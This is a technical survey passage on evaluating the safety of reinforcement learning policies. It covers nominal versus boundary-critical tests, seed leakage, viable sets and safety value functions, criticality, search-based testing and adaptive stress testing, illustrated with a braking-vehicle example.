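Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, counted the two kinds of failure separately. They asked whether an agent that encountered a danger in a limited number of training environments avoids the same danger in new ones, where it gets one attempt and cannot learn from it.

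Kenton and colleagues first experimented on a five-by-five grid with one goal and one square of lava. The goal earned a reward of 1 and the lava −1, and the episode ended after 50 steps if the agent reached neither. They treated running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as a catastrophe. The agent saw the whole map in one version and only a three-by-three window in the other, where it uncovered the rest by moving around. The training and test sets were disjoint samples from one distribution of starting states, so these are nominal tests.

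The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. After training on 1,000 environments, DQN agents still entered the lava in new ones. Kenton and colleagues plot the catastrophe rates as curves and give no percentages in the text, but they report that agents could perform perfectly in the training environments and fail dangerously in the test environments. Agents that missed the goal often ended up in the lava instead of harmlessly running out of time.

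The two versions of the grid also show that the gaps don't always change together. Agents that saw the whole map solved more of the new environments than agents with the small window, but the two groups had similar catastrophe rates.

Two changes helped. The first was an ensemble of nine networks, trained independently from different starting weights, whose estimates the agent averaged before choosing an action. In one test environment, a single network rated the move into the lava highest, but the average of all nine favoured another move. The second was a classifier that blocked actions. Kenton and colleagues trained it after the agent, using recorded states and actions labelled by whether a catastrophe had occurred. At test time, if the classifier predicted with enough confidence that the agent's preferred action would lead to a catastrophe, the agent tried its next choice. If every action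 was blocked, the episode ended.

Both changes reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training environments. However, with more than 100 training environments, agents that used the classifier solved fewer new environments than plain DQN agents did, possibly because the classifier raised too many false alarms.

The second set of experiments used a simplified CoinRun in which lava was the only danger. Kenton and colleagues trained five agents with PPO on each of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels, then combined the five by majority vote or by averaging their action preferences. Neither method did significantly better than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement at 10 levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results differ from those in the grid because of the timing of the danger. In the grid, the catastrophe comes one step after the bad action, whereas in CoinRun the agent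 lands in the lava several steps after it jumps and can't avoid it once in the air.

The braking vehicle shows why this delay matters. At 20 m/s, a classifier that looks a tenth of a second ahead would flag the danger only when the obstacle was 2 metres away, but even the strongest brakes in training need 25 metres to stop the vehicle.

The ensemble was still somewhat useful for predicting catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues combined the average of the five agents' value estimates with how much those estimates disagreed, and tested on 1,000 new levels whether this score predicted a catastrophe. Including disagreement improved predictions one step before a catastrophe for agents trained on 10 levels, but it helped less at ten steps or with more training levels. A one-step warning is of limited use to a human supervisor in this game, because the agent has often already jumped by then.

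### What later work changed

The main finding, that avoiding failures during training does not guarantee safety in new environments, has held up. Kwon, Lamp and Feng reported the same pattern in 2026 for simulated diabetes patients. The CoinRun result about ensembles is weaker evidence than it looks, because 200 training levels is very few by the standard of the table above. Ensembles might help more, or less, with an agent trained on 10,000 levels. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) later tested another policy ensemble on CoinRun with 500 training levels, but it used the version that rewards only the coin, so its score doesn't separate falls from timeouts.

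Measurement has improved more clearly. Kenton and colleagues put the penalty for lava into the reward, whereas later safety studies usually record cost separately. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021) trained on 100 driving scenes, tested on 50 others and assigned a cost of 1 to each collision. An expert could take over during training to prevent accidents, but the test ran the learned policy alone, so the results measured the policy's own safety rather than that of the policy and expert together. The study used MetaDrive instead of Safety Gym because MetaDrive allowed separate training and test scenes.

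### New layouts and reused environments in current benchmarks

Safety-Gymnasium and similar robot suites lack a separate test set, but this matters less if the generator produces a new layout for every episode. The agent then has little chance to memorise any layout, so its recent training results are close to those of a nominal test. On CoinRun, for example, agents with an unlimited supply of training levels solved 98.1% of levels in training and 98.3% in testing.

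CRAX follows the same approach. Tomilin and colleagues place hazards at random in several of its eight tasks and describe no separate set of test layouts. They describe evaluation episodes run with the final policy in the main text, but attribute the reported figures to training rollouts in an appendix. This discrepancy would matter little for judging overfitting if every episode used a fresh layout, but otherwise the figures would reflect performance in the training environments.

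Three of the tasks have no layout to vary. They require a robot to walk below a speed limit, keep its body low, or keep certain feet off the ground. The robot and the limit are fixed at each difficulty level, so a new random seed does not create a new context. Evaluation on these tasks mostly repeats the training environment, so a low cost shows that the policy learned the task but not that it generalises.

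Computing time is no longer a good reason to skip a held-out set. CRAX simulates about a million steps per second on its goal-reaching task, so 10,000 new episodes of 1,000 steps would take around ten seconds. Some recent studies do include held-out tests. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, holds out target velocities.

### Leakage through random seeds

A level generator normally builds the same environment from the same seed, which makes tests repeatable but also easy to contaminate. If a team seeds both training and testing with 42, the first test environments may be exact copies of the first training ones, and the team may not notice because the code runs normally and the results look excellent.

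Using different seed numbers doesn't always produce unseen scenarios. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies on a pool of 10,000 MetaDrive scenarios and tested them on seeds 10000 to 10049, which look like new scenarios. But the evaluation procedure divided each seed by the pool size and kept the remainder, so seed 10000 became scenario 0, seed 10001 became scenario 1, and so on. They disclose this themselves: "The evaluation set therefore lies within the training pool."

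The overlap is unknown because the scenarios used in each run were not recorded. Each run lasted a million steps, with at most 1,000 steps per episode, so it had at least 1,000 episodes. If the simulator chose scenarios uniformly, 1,000 episodes would cover about 10% of the pool, including about 5 of the 50 test scenarios. With 4,000 shorter episodes, about 16 test scenarios would be covered. An earlier version of the evaluation used a pool of only 100 scenarios, which a run of the same length would almost certainly have covered completely. The test scenarios would not have been exact copies of those seen in training, since training randomised the traffic separately from the map.

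Tetteh and Fleming correctly conclude that their MetaDrive results measure in-distribution performance and not transfer. Nominal tests are in-distribution too, but there is no assurance that the MetaDrive test scenarios were new, so the results can't be used to estimate the generalisation gap. The comparison between methods is less affected, because all the policies faced the same test scenarios. The image-based bonus reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 from 31.6% to 19.4% on the hardest setting, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% on the easiest.

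The same study describes two other reasons why the same seed may not give the same episode. MetaDrive could draw new traffic at every reset, whatever the scenario seed, and a simulator reused between episodes carried over some of its state. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each test episode, then repeated five episodes and got identical returns, costs and lengths. Bullet Safety-Gym, another of their simulators, did not reproduce the same start from the same seed, so they used 200 unpaired random episodes per run.

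A tester can catch most of these problems by recording what the simulator loaded. The simplest method is to save a fingerprint of each map generated during training and compare it with those of the test maps. Repeating a few test episodes with the same seeds shows whether the seed controls everything it should. A large seed space also makes repeated levels less likely. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ possible seeds, and its agents trained on unlimited levels saw about two million, so a new draw would repeat one of them about once in 2,000 times.

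### What a nominal pass supports

If deployment draws environments from the same distribution as training, the policy's expected cost is the same in deployment as on the nominal family. Passing the nominal test is therefore good evidence of average safety under those conditions. This evidence applies to the tested policy, not to the training algorithm. Tetteh and Fleming trained two groups of policies with the same settings and the same four seeds, and the groups' rates of high-cost episodes differed by 11.5 percentage points. In CRAX, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean score when averaging over two training runs and ±22% over five.

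Rare situations can escape the test entirely. If one environment in a thousand contains a hazard that the policy cannot handle, a set of 50 test environments has a 95% chance of missing it. (Confidence limits for rare violations need their own treatment.)

A policy can also pass by avoiding anything difficult. On the hardest version of CRAX's leg-lifting task, five of the safe algorithms had average costs below 2 and rewards of 0.1 or less, while unconstrained PPO had a reward of 15.6. The five algorithms' costs were low because their robots had barely learned to walk. In Tetteh and Fleming's hardest driving setting, 28.6% of episodes with the image-based bonus had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so part of the improvement there may come from cars driving less. A nominal result should therefore always report reward alongside cost.

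Even a useful policy can be so cautious that nominal tests leave much of the problem untested. For example, a vehicle that brakes early is never 26 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s in nominal tests, so they don't show what it will do if a sensor fault or another driver puts it there. Some tasks are also too easy to test safety. In the easiest versions of two CRAX tasks, PPO stayed within the cost budget without taking cost into account.

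The nominal result is still needed to interpret the other two families. Suppose a policy never collides on its training environments but collides in 10% of wet-road tests and 8% of nominal tests with matching margins. Most of the problem is then overfitting, and more training environments would probably help more than training on wet roads. Without the nominal result, a reader could wrongly attribute all the wet-road collisions to the wet road. Boundary-critical tests need the same comparison, because a policy that often crashes even when it has plenty of room will also crash when space is tight.

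## What counts as a safety boundary

Boundary-critical tests start close to a boundary, but papers on safe reinforcement learning use that word for at least four things:

- The edge of the forbidden region separates states in which harm is occurring from all others.
- The edge of the viable set separates states from which some policy can still avoid harm from states in which it is too late.
- The cost budget separates policies whose expected cost is at most $d$ from policies that exceed it.
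- Each policy also has a survival boundary, which separates the starts it gets through safely from those it does not.

### Four boundaries for one vehicle

For the braking vehicle at 20 m/s, with brakes of 8 m/s², the four boundaries lie in different places:

| Boundary | Location |
|---|---|
| Edge of the forbidden region | 0 m from the obstacle |
| Edge of the viable set | 25 m |
| Survival boundary of a policy that brakes only on crossing the 33.3 m mark | 33.3 m |
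| Cost budget | No distance: it is a collision rate |

At this speed, a vehicle 10 metres from the obstacle will hit it under any policy, even though the vehicle has touched nothing yet and its cost is still 0.

The survival boundary depends on the policy. The policy in the table crashes if it starts inside its braking mark, as it did in the earlier test at 26 metres. A policy that brakes whenever it is inside that mark survives every start at 25 metres or more, so its survival boundary is the edge of the viable set. On the wet road, both policies brake too late at this speed, so neither has a safe start.

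A policy can never survive a start outside the viable set, because its survival would prove that the start was viable. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts this in terms of regions, with the feasible region of any policy being a subset of the maximum feasible region. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier training method that confused these two regions by judging each state by how often the policy still in training came to harm from it. A weak policy fails from many harmless states, so the method marked them as unsafe and kept the agent away from the experience that would have corrected the mistake. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a beginner who drives off a narrow road several times and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. They instead train a separate recovery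 policy solely to avoid harm, and judge states by how well that policy does. A tester who located the boundary from the tested policy's own crashes would make the same mistake as the earlier method and dismiss a start at 30 metres as impossible.

*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety boundary for a cost budget $d$ as the set of policies whose expected cost equals $d$. This boundary does not correspond to any position on the road. With a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode, a policy that collides in one episode out of 100 is on the boundary, whether its vehicle is parked or about to crash.

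Fan and colleagues also prove that the best constrained policies normally lie on this boundary. In a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, if every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost exceeds the budget, then every optimal policy within the budget has an average cost equal to it. Suppose a policy with an average cost of 15 were optimal under a budget of 25, while an unconstrained policy earned more reward at a cost of 65. Using the unconstrained policy in a random fifth of episodes would raise the average cost to exactly 25 and increase the average reward, so the original policy could not have been optimal. Being on the budget boundary is therefore a normal result of successful training, as with the CRAX algorithms that finished within 0.2 of their budget, and doesn't indicate how close the agent comes to harm in any particular state.

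### The safety value function

To locate the edge of the viable set, let $g(s)$ be the distance to harm in state $s$, negative once harm has occurred. For the vehicle, this is the distance to the obstacle. For a robot car in Safety-Gymnasium, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, used the distance to the nearest pillar or wall, minus a clearance of 2 centimetres. The safety value function is the best achievable minimum of this distance:

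$$V(s) = \sup_{\pi}\, \inf_{t \ge 0}\, g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The safety margin $V(s)$ is the smallest distance to harm reached from $s$ under the policy that keeps that distance largest. The viable set contains every state with $V(s) \ge 0$. The vehicle's best policy is to brake at once as hard as it can, which gives $V = d_0 - v^2/(2a)$, the margin used in the earlier examples. When $V$ is negative, its magnitude is the distance by which the vehicle would overshoot if the obstacle were not solid.

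Names for these sets vary. Oh and colleagues call the viable set the "maximal controlled-invariant safe set", while *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it the "maximum endlessly feasible region". Zhang and colleagues call the states from which harm is unavoidable "dead ends".

The definition compares whole policies, but a recursion reduces this to one action at a time. With $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows action $a$, *CrossSafe* (2026) gives it as

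$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\}.$$

The margin $V$ is the smaller of the present distance to harm and the best margin the agent can have after its next action. For example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 26 metres from the obstacle, and can brake at 8 m/s², with half a second between decisions. If it brakes, it covers 9 metres and slows to 16 m/s by the next decision. It is then 17 metres from the obstacle and needs 16 metres to stop, so its margin is 1 metre. If it coasts, it is 16 metres away and needs 25 metres to stop, so its margin is −9 metres. The better of these margins is 1 metre, which is less than the present distance of 26 metres, so $V = 1$.

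In an environment without randomness, the best action never reduces the margin, so any loss of margin results from the policy's choice and shows when the policy made a mistake. On the wet road with the obstacle 60 metres ahead, the late-braking policy starts with a 10-metre margin and loses all of it by coasting for half a second. It starts braking 0.8 seconds later and then collides with the obstacle. A log of $V$ shows when the collision became unavoidable, unlike a log of costs, which records only the collision.

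The margin has the same unit as $g$, and the choice of unit affects which tests count as close. With 1 metre of margin, a vehicle at 20 m/s can delay braking by 0.05 seconds, and a vehicle at 10 m/s by 0.1 seconds. A test set defined by a margin of at most 1 metre therefore requires faster reactions at higher speeds, while one defined in seconds does not.

### Exact and learned boundaries

A tester can calculate $V$ exactly if they know the best way to avoid harm and a state that remains safe indefinitely. For the vehicle, these are full braking and standing still. Without a known safe state, the tester would have to follow each escape forever to be sure it succeeds.

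Knowing a safe state also helps when there is no formula. Oh and colleagues used the fact that their robot car is safe once it stops. They simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the simulated car reached a safe stop. They recorded no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. A simulated safe stop proves that the starting state is viable, but a simulated crash is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because a better fallback policy might have stopped in time.

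For small systems, a computer can divide the state space into a grid and apply the recursion to every point. Oh and colleagues say this method works for at most six continuous dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid over the vehicle's speed and distance has 10,000 points, while a six-dimensional grid has a trillion. The observations in their two robot tasks had 40 and 72 dimensions.

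Beyond that size, $V$ usually has to be learned from simulated experience, and the recursion causes a difficulty. Consider a vehicle parked 10 metres from the obstacle that stays where it is. The recursion becomes $V = \min\{10, V\}$, which is true for $V = 10$ but also for $V = -5$ or any other number up to 10. An algorithm that starts from a wrong estimate may never correct it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a discounted version introduced by Fisac and colleagues in 2019. For the best policy, it reads

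$$V_\gamma(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\, g(s),\; \max_{a} V_\gamma\big(f(s,a)\big) \Big\},$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and acts as the probability that the episode continues for another step. For the parked vehicle, the only solution is now 10.

The discounted value is too optimistic because it gives some weight to the chance that the episode ends before the harm occurs. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle's calculated edge moves from 25 metres to about 22.9. A start at 24 metres would then count as viable, although no policy can pass it. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.995, the value Oh and colleagues used to train their fallback policy, roughly halves the error. The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, according to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026).

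Approximating the value with a neural network adds errors. When Oh and colleagues relied on the learned value alone, without simulating the stop, they saw fewer violations than with either comparison method, but still some. A learned boundary can therefore guide the choice of tests, but a tester who needs certainty that a starting state is viable needs to find a policy that stays safe from that state.

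### Bad states and boundary states

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) defines the boundary without measuring distances, which suits video games and other tasks with discrete states. An "unsafe" state is one in which a violation occurs. A "bad" state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1. A "boundary" state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. Tappler and colleagues search for boundary states and start tests near them. They avoid starting in bad states because every policy fails from there, so the test couldn't show whether the agent had learned to be safe.

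A boundary state is thus a last chance to choose correctly. For the vehicle, these states form a band whose width depends on the simulator's time step, so changing the time step also changes the test family. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, one step of coasting at 20 m/s covers 2 metres, so the boundary states run from 25 to 27 metres. With a decision every 0.01 seconds, they run only from 25 to 25.2 metres.

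Randomness causes a more serious problem. Suppose the vehicle is 26 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and there is a 99% chance that its braking will drop to 4 m/s² at the first step and stay there. It would then need about 50 metres to stop, so it crashes at least 99% of the time under any policy. Under the definition, this state still isn't bad, because harm is not certain. It is a boundary state, because any action can lead to a bad state. A tester who followed the definition would therefore accept it as a fair test.

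Requiring certainty of safety leads to the opposite problem. Oh and colleagues include a state in the viable set only if some policy starting from that state can avoid harm with probability 1. If the brakes have a one-in-a-million chance of failing completely, the viable set contains no state in which the vehicle is moving towards the obstacle, however far away the obstacle is.

Both definitions concern the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from a state:

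$$p^*(s) = \inf_{\pi}\, \Pr\big(\text{harm occurs} \mid s, \pi\big).$$

Tappler and colleagues' bad states have $p^* = 1$, and Oh and colleagues' viable states have $p^* = 0$. The two definitions agree when there is no randomness, because every state then has a $p^*$ of either 0 or 1. Randomness gives many states a value between 0 and 1, and neither definition distinguishes a one-in-a-million risk from a 99% risk.

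### A probability threshold and its price

The natural fix is to choose a tolerance $\delta$ and count a state as viable when $p^*(s) \le \delta$. A tolerance of 5% rules out the start with the unreliable brakes as a fair test but allows the one with a one-in-a-million risk. Zhang and colleagues' method uses a related threshold, replacing any action whose estimated future cost reaches it. The estimate comes from a network called a safety critic, and it gives the probability of eventual failure if cost is 1 for failure and later costs are not discounted.

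They prove that a suitable threshold keeps the agent out of dead ends, but only in an environment without randomness. In such an environment, with discounting, a dead end that leads to failure within $H$ steps has a cost of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$, while the best policy's cost from a safe state is 0. For the vehicle at 20 m/s, with a decision every 0.1 seconds and $\gamma = 0.99$, the gap runs from 0 to about 0.79, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Randomness fills this gap with intermediate values, and discounting then makes it hard to distinguish unlikely harm from distant harm. A certain crash 69 steps away has a discounted cost of about 0.5, the same as a 50% chance of crashing immediately.

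A threshold on probability complicates testing even if the tester knows $p^*$ exactly. A violation no longer proves that the policy made a mistake. If 200 tests each have an unavoidable risk of 5%, even a perfect policy will fail about ten of them, so the tester has to compare the policy's violation rate with the lowest achievable rate, not zero. Even the best policy also can no longer guarantee that the agent will stay in the viable set. Bad luck can take the agent from a state with a 5% risk to one where harm is certain, without any wrong action.

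The threshold also has no meaning without a time limit. An unavoidable risk of one in 100,000 per step is about 1% over 1,000 steps but 63% over 100,000. Two teams with different tolerances will draw different boundaries in the same environment, so they have to publish the tolerance with their results.

Another approach is to plan for the worst case. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a value function in which an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbances to bring the agent as close to harm as possible. If braking deceleration can vary between 6 and 8 m/s² during a stop, the viable edge at 20 m/s moves from 25 to 33.3 metres. This approach requires limits on the disturbances but not their probabilities. The result depends heavily on those limits, since allowing complete brake failure would again leave no moving vehicle in the viable set.

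### Criticality

Another way to find dangerous moments is to disturb the policy and see how much it loses. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of time $t$ as the expected loss of reward if the agent takes $n$ random actions from that point and then returns to its policy:

$$c(t, n; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'(t,n)}[R].$$

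Here $R$ is the discounted reward from time $t$ onwards, and $\pi'(t,n)$ is the policy with the $n$ random actions inserted. In the video game Pong, a few random moves don't matter while the ball is far away, but one wrong move can lose the point when the ball is near the paddle. Grushin and colleagues also define a "safety margin" as the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a chosen tolerance, whereas the margin defined by $V$ measures distance to harm.

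One way to estimate criticality is to save the state of the game, replay it at least ten times with different random actions and average the loss. This is too slow during play, so the gap between the policy's ratings of its best and worst actions serves as a quick substitute. In tests on two agents playing the shooting game Beamrider, with a tolerance of one unit of reward, one agent's estimated margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes but only 2.5 just before its ship was destroyed. For the other agent, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0.

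Criticality depends on the policy as well as the state. If the policy is already heading for disaster, random actions can't make the outcome much worse, so criticality can be low at the most dangerous moment. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but find that the quick substitute usually stays high in such cases, probably because the policy has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. They considered measuring the loss against an optimal policy, which would make criticality depend only on the environment, but decided against it because finding such a policy may be intractable. Calculating the viable set involves much the same difficulty.

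A drop in reward also does not always mean danger. Random braking 80 metres from the obstacle delays the vehicle and lowers its discounted reward, but brings it no closer to harm. At 26 metres, random actions can cause a collision and still raise the reward, because the vehicle makes slightly more progress by crashing than by stopping safely. Criticality would then be negative where a mistake is most harmful. In Tappler and colleagues' experiments, agents with higher rewards generally failed fewer safety tests, but among the lightly trained agents, the safest had the lowest rewards.

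Replacing reward with cost in the formula solves this part of the problem. The formula then gives the expected extra harm from $n$ random actions, which for the vehicle is the increase in collision probability. This quantity still depends on the policy, so it is better suited to deciding when a human should supervise a particular agent than to building a test set for comparing several agents.

### Matching the boundary to the claim

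A tester can claim that a policy caused no harm in a set of episodes just by checking whether it entered the forbidden region. This check requires no model of what was avoidable, but it gives the same result for a vehicle that stopped 20 metres short of the region and one that stopped 20 centimetres short.

The cost budget limits only the average harm over many episodes, so it suits claims about that average but is a poor basis for claims about individual accidents. It is the right boundary when a limited amount of harm is acceptable and a good episode can offset a harmful one, as with wear on a machine.

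To know when it is safe to hand control to a policy, an operator needs the policy's survival boundary. The policy in the table, for example, should not take over at 20 m/s with less than 33.3 metres to go. The boundary has to be remeasured after every round of training and whenever the brakes or the road change.

Boundary-critical tests should use the edge of the viable set, because only that set supports the claim that a policy avoids harm whenever harm is avoidable. The edge is the same for every policy tested in the same environment, so all of them can face the same starts. For the policy in the table, the starts between 25 and 33.3 metres matter most, because a better policy would survive them.

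## Constructing boundary-critical tests

Ordinary episodes rarely start with little room to spare, so testers have to build such starts. There are four main ways to do it, and they need different things from the tester:

| Method | What the tester needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at chosen margins | A formula or computed value for the margin, and a simulator that can start from any state | Starts at known distances from the boundary |
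| Searching for a solution | A simulator that can return to earlier states, a goal and a definition of harm | Points where one wrong action can be fatal |
| Replaying near-failures | Logs detailed enough to rebuild the state | Starts close to dangers that some policy has already met |
| Searching for failures | The policy, a simulator and a failure signal | Situations in which that policy fails |

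### Sampling starts at chosen margins

The procedure used earlier for the braking vehicle also works for other systems whose margin has a formula. The tester picks a margin and solves for the state variable left open, which for the vehicle was the obstacle's distance.

The unit of the margin affects how easy the results are to interpret. Suppose a policy always brakes correctly but 0.1 seconds late. The delay adds 2 metres to its stopping distance at 20 m/s and 1 metre at 10 m/s. On starts with 1.5 metres to spare, it crashes at any speed above 15 m/s, so with speeds spread evenly between 10 and 20 m/s it fails half the tests and looks erratic. Dividing each margin by the vehicle's speed converts it to seconds and makes it clear that the policy fails every start with less than 0.1 seconds to spare and passes all the others. A few fixed levels, such as 0.05, 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, are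 enough to show roughly where the failures stop.

When no formula gives the boundary, the tester can find it by repeated halving, using the best escape policy available. At 20 m/s with brakes of 8 m/s², full braking fails from 20 metres and succeeds from 40, so the tester tries 30, then 25, and continues halving the interval. Ten halvings locate the boundary to within 2 centimetres. An imperfect escape policy will crash from some starts that a better one would survive, which puts the estimated boundary too far from the obstacle. The tests are then slightly easier than their labels suggest, but they can still be passed. A learned value function can put the boundary too close to the obstacle, as the discounted value did earlier, which makes some of the tests impossible to pass.

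This method suits systems that can be described with a few numbers. In traffic with five other cars, a huge number of arrangements leave exactly one metre to spare, so the tester has to decide which to test.

### Searching for a solution and keeping the points where the search backed up

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* finds boundary states without calculating any margins. Tappler and colleagues use a depth-first search, which follows one sequence of actions as far as it can and backs up when the sequence fails. The search works as follows:

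1. From the current state, try an action and see which state follows.
2. If that state is unsafe, go back and try another action. If it is new and safe, continue from there.
3. If every action from a state has failed, mark the state as explored and back up one more step.
4. Stop on reaching the goal. The path that got there, without the abandoned branches, is the reference trace.
5. Keep each state on the reference trace from which the search had entered a branch and later abandoned it. These are the boundary states.

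For example, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 metres from the obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s², and makes a decision every half second. The goal is to stop without a collision, and the search always tries coasting before braking. It coasts to 30 metres and then to 20. Every sequence of actions from there ends in a crash, so the search backs up to 30 metres and brakes instead. The state at 30 metres is therefore a boundary state. The search backs up four more times before the vehicle stops, the last time to the state where the vehicle is 2 metres away and moving at 4 m/s.

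The method finds only some of the boundary states, and which ones it finds depends on the order in which it tries actions. If the search had tried braking first, the vehicle would have stopped 15 metres short without any backtracking, and there would be no boundary states to test. The search also never revisits a state on the same path, so it can wrongly classify a state as having no escape when the only escape is to go back the way the agent came.

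In a random environment, one attempt at an action may miss a possible outcome. Tappler and colleagues therefore repeat every action. An outcome with probability $p$ fails to appear in $r$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^r$. To see it with confidence $c$, the number of repetitions has to be at least

$$\text{rep}(c,p) = \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

If the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.1 and the tester wants 90% confidence, the result is 21.9, which rounds up to 22 repetitions of every action in every state. This is enough to observe any one outcome with the chosen confidence, but not all possible states, as Tappler and colleagues claim. If an action has ten equally likely outcomes, 22 attempts will show all ten only about 30% of the time. Rarer outcomes also require many more repetitions, with a probability of one in 1,000 requiring about 2,300.

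Once the search has finished, there are three ways to turn the boundary states into tests:

- The **simple suite** has one test for each boundary state. It replays the actions of the reference trace up to that state and then hands control to the agent.
- The **interval suite** adds handovers a few steps before and after each boundary state. With an interval of 2, there are five tests for each one. All of them stay on the reference trace, which is known to lead to the goal.
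- The **action-coverage suite** goes back $k$ steps from each boundary state and forces every possible sequence of $k$ actions before handing over. With two actions and $k = 3$ this gives eight tests for each boundary state, and with six actions it gives 216.

The action-coverage suite needs the most caution. Tappler and colleagues discard a test if the forced actions consistently end the episode. But a forced jump might leave the character in mid-air above a pit, with the episode still running but no action able to save it. Any agent would fail such a test. Tests in the simple and interval suites don't have this problem in a deterministic game, because the rest of the reference trace shows how to survive.

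After the handover, the agent plays for a fixed number of steps and fails if it reaches an unsafe state. This number must be well above the length of the shortest path to an unsafe state, or the test may end before a mistake leads to one. Tappler and colleagues used 40 steps in their experiments on Super Mario Bros. and ran each test 10 times. They compared agents with different sets of moves. The agent that could only run fast and jump to the right failed about 10% of the simple suite, while the one with the largest set of moves failed about 38%. Every agent committed violations in every suite. The interval suite also revealed violations at the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite had missed. The agent with the most moves had the fewest failures at the early boundary states, which training had covered most.

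These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were double deep Q-networks built from a tutorial and trained for 80,000 episodes each. The search used only fast running and jumping to the right, the same moves as the agent that did best, so the replayed situations may have been more familiar to that agent, which complicates the comparison.

The method treats the agent as a black box, so it works as well for a policy trained in 2026 as for one trained in 2022. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, whereas training took several days on a cluster. The method needs either a small set of discrete actions or a sensible way to merge similar states. A robot with 20 continuously controlled joints has too many possible movements for this kind of search.

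### Replaying near-failures

A team that has already run its policies in a simulator probably has near-failures in its logs. To reuse them, the team finds moments when the margin became small, rebuilds the state from just before each one, slightly changes speeds, positions or timing, and recalculates the margin. It discards states with a negative margin and runs the policy from the rest to test whether it can handle that type of danger or only the exact case in the log.

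Changing the recorded cases matters because a policy may have memorized them. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) tested replay without changes, running the finished agent from starting conditions that had caused failures during training, most recent first. For a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, this typically found a fall in about 10,000 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents passed every recorded case and still fell from other starts. On a driving task, fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could occur in the test distribution, and none of them caused a crash.

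*Guardian* varies the recorded critical states that it replays. It trains an agent alongside a guard that replaces any action outside a predefined safe set with the nearest action inside it. The evaluation compares this method with four alternatives on the Atari game Seaquest: no guard, a guard that only masks actions, a constrained agent trained with a penalty on cost, and a classifier that blocks actions. *Guardian* had the highest accuracy in "margin scanning", the test that shifts the boundary slightly. Its median time to first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the classifier, the best of the alternatives on this measure.

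If the risk were the same at every step, these medians would imply about a 7% chance of a violation within 1,000 steps with *Guardian* and 15% with the classifier. But the risk almost certainly varies. An agent that survives the critical moment may spend most of the remaining episode in easy conditions, so a median of thousands of steps reflects long-run behaviour more than the escape, and margin scanning tests the boundary more directly.

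The published description omits how the critical states were chosen, how large the changes were and how many episodes the medians cover. It also describes the guard as guaranteeing safe steps, so it is unclear what counts as a violation. Presumably some harm falls outside the guard's rule. In the paper's appendix, an agent with the same guard but ordinary value updates went about as long before its first violation, even though its play had collapsed during training. A long time without a violation therefore doesn't show that the agent can do its job.

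### Searching for failures with an optimiser

A tester can treat finding failures as an optimisation problem instead of waiting for them to occur. An early and influential version is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The tester is a second learning agent whose actions are disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other aircraft. The system under test responds as it normally would.

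The tester looks for the most likely route to failure. Write $x_t$ for the disturbance at step $t$, $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for its probability under a model of the environment, and $E$ for the set of failure states. The problem is then

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E .$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the tester can receive the log-probability of each disturbance as a reward. This reward alone doesn't encourage failures. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to add a fixed penalty for runs that end without a failure and, optionally, a score that ranks those runs by how promising they were. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) states that the simulator can stay a black box as long as it reports how likely each disturbance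 was and whether a failure occurred.

Likelihood matters because a tester with enough freedom can almost always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid it, so testers learn little about the system from the crash. Suppose one route to a collision needs a single disturbance with a probability of one in 1,000, and another needs three independent disturbances with a probability of one in 20 each, or one in 8,000 together. The search should prefer the single disturbance, even though each of the other three is more likely by itself.

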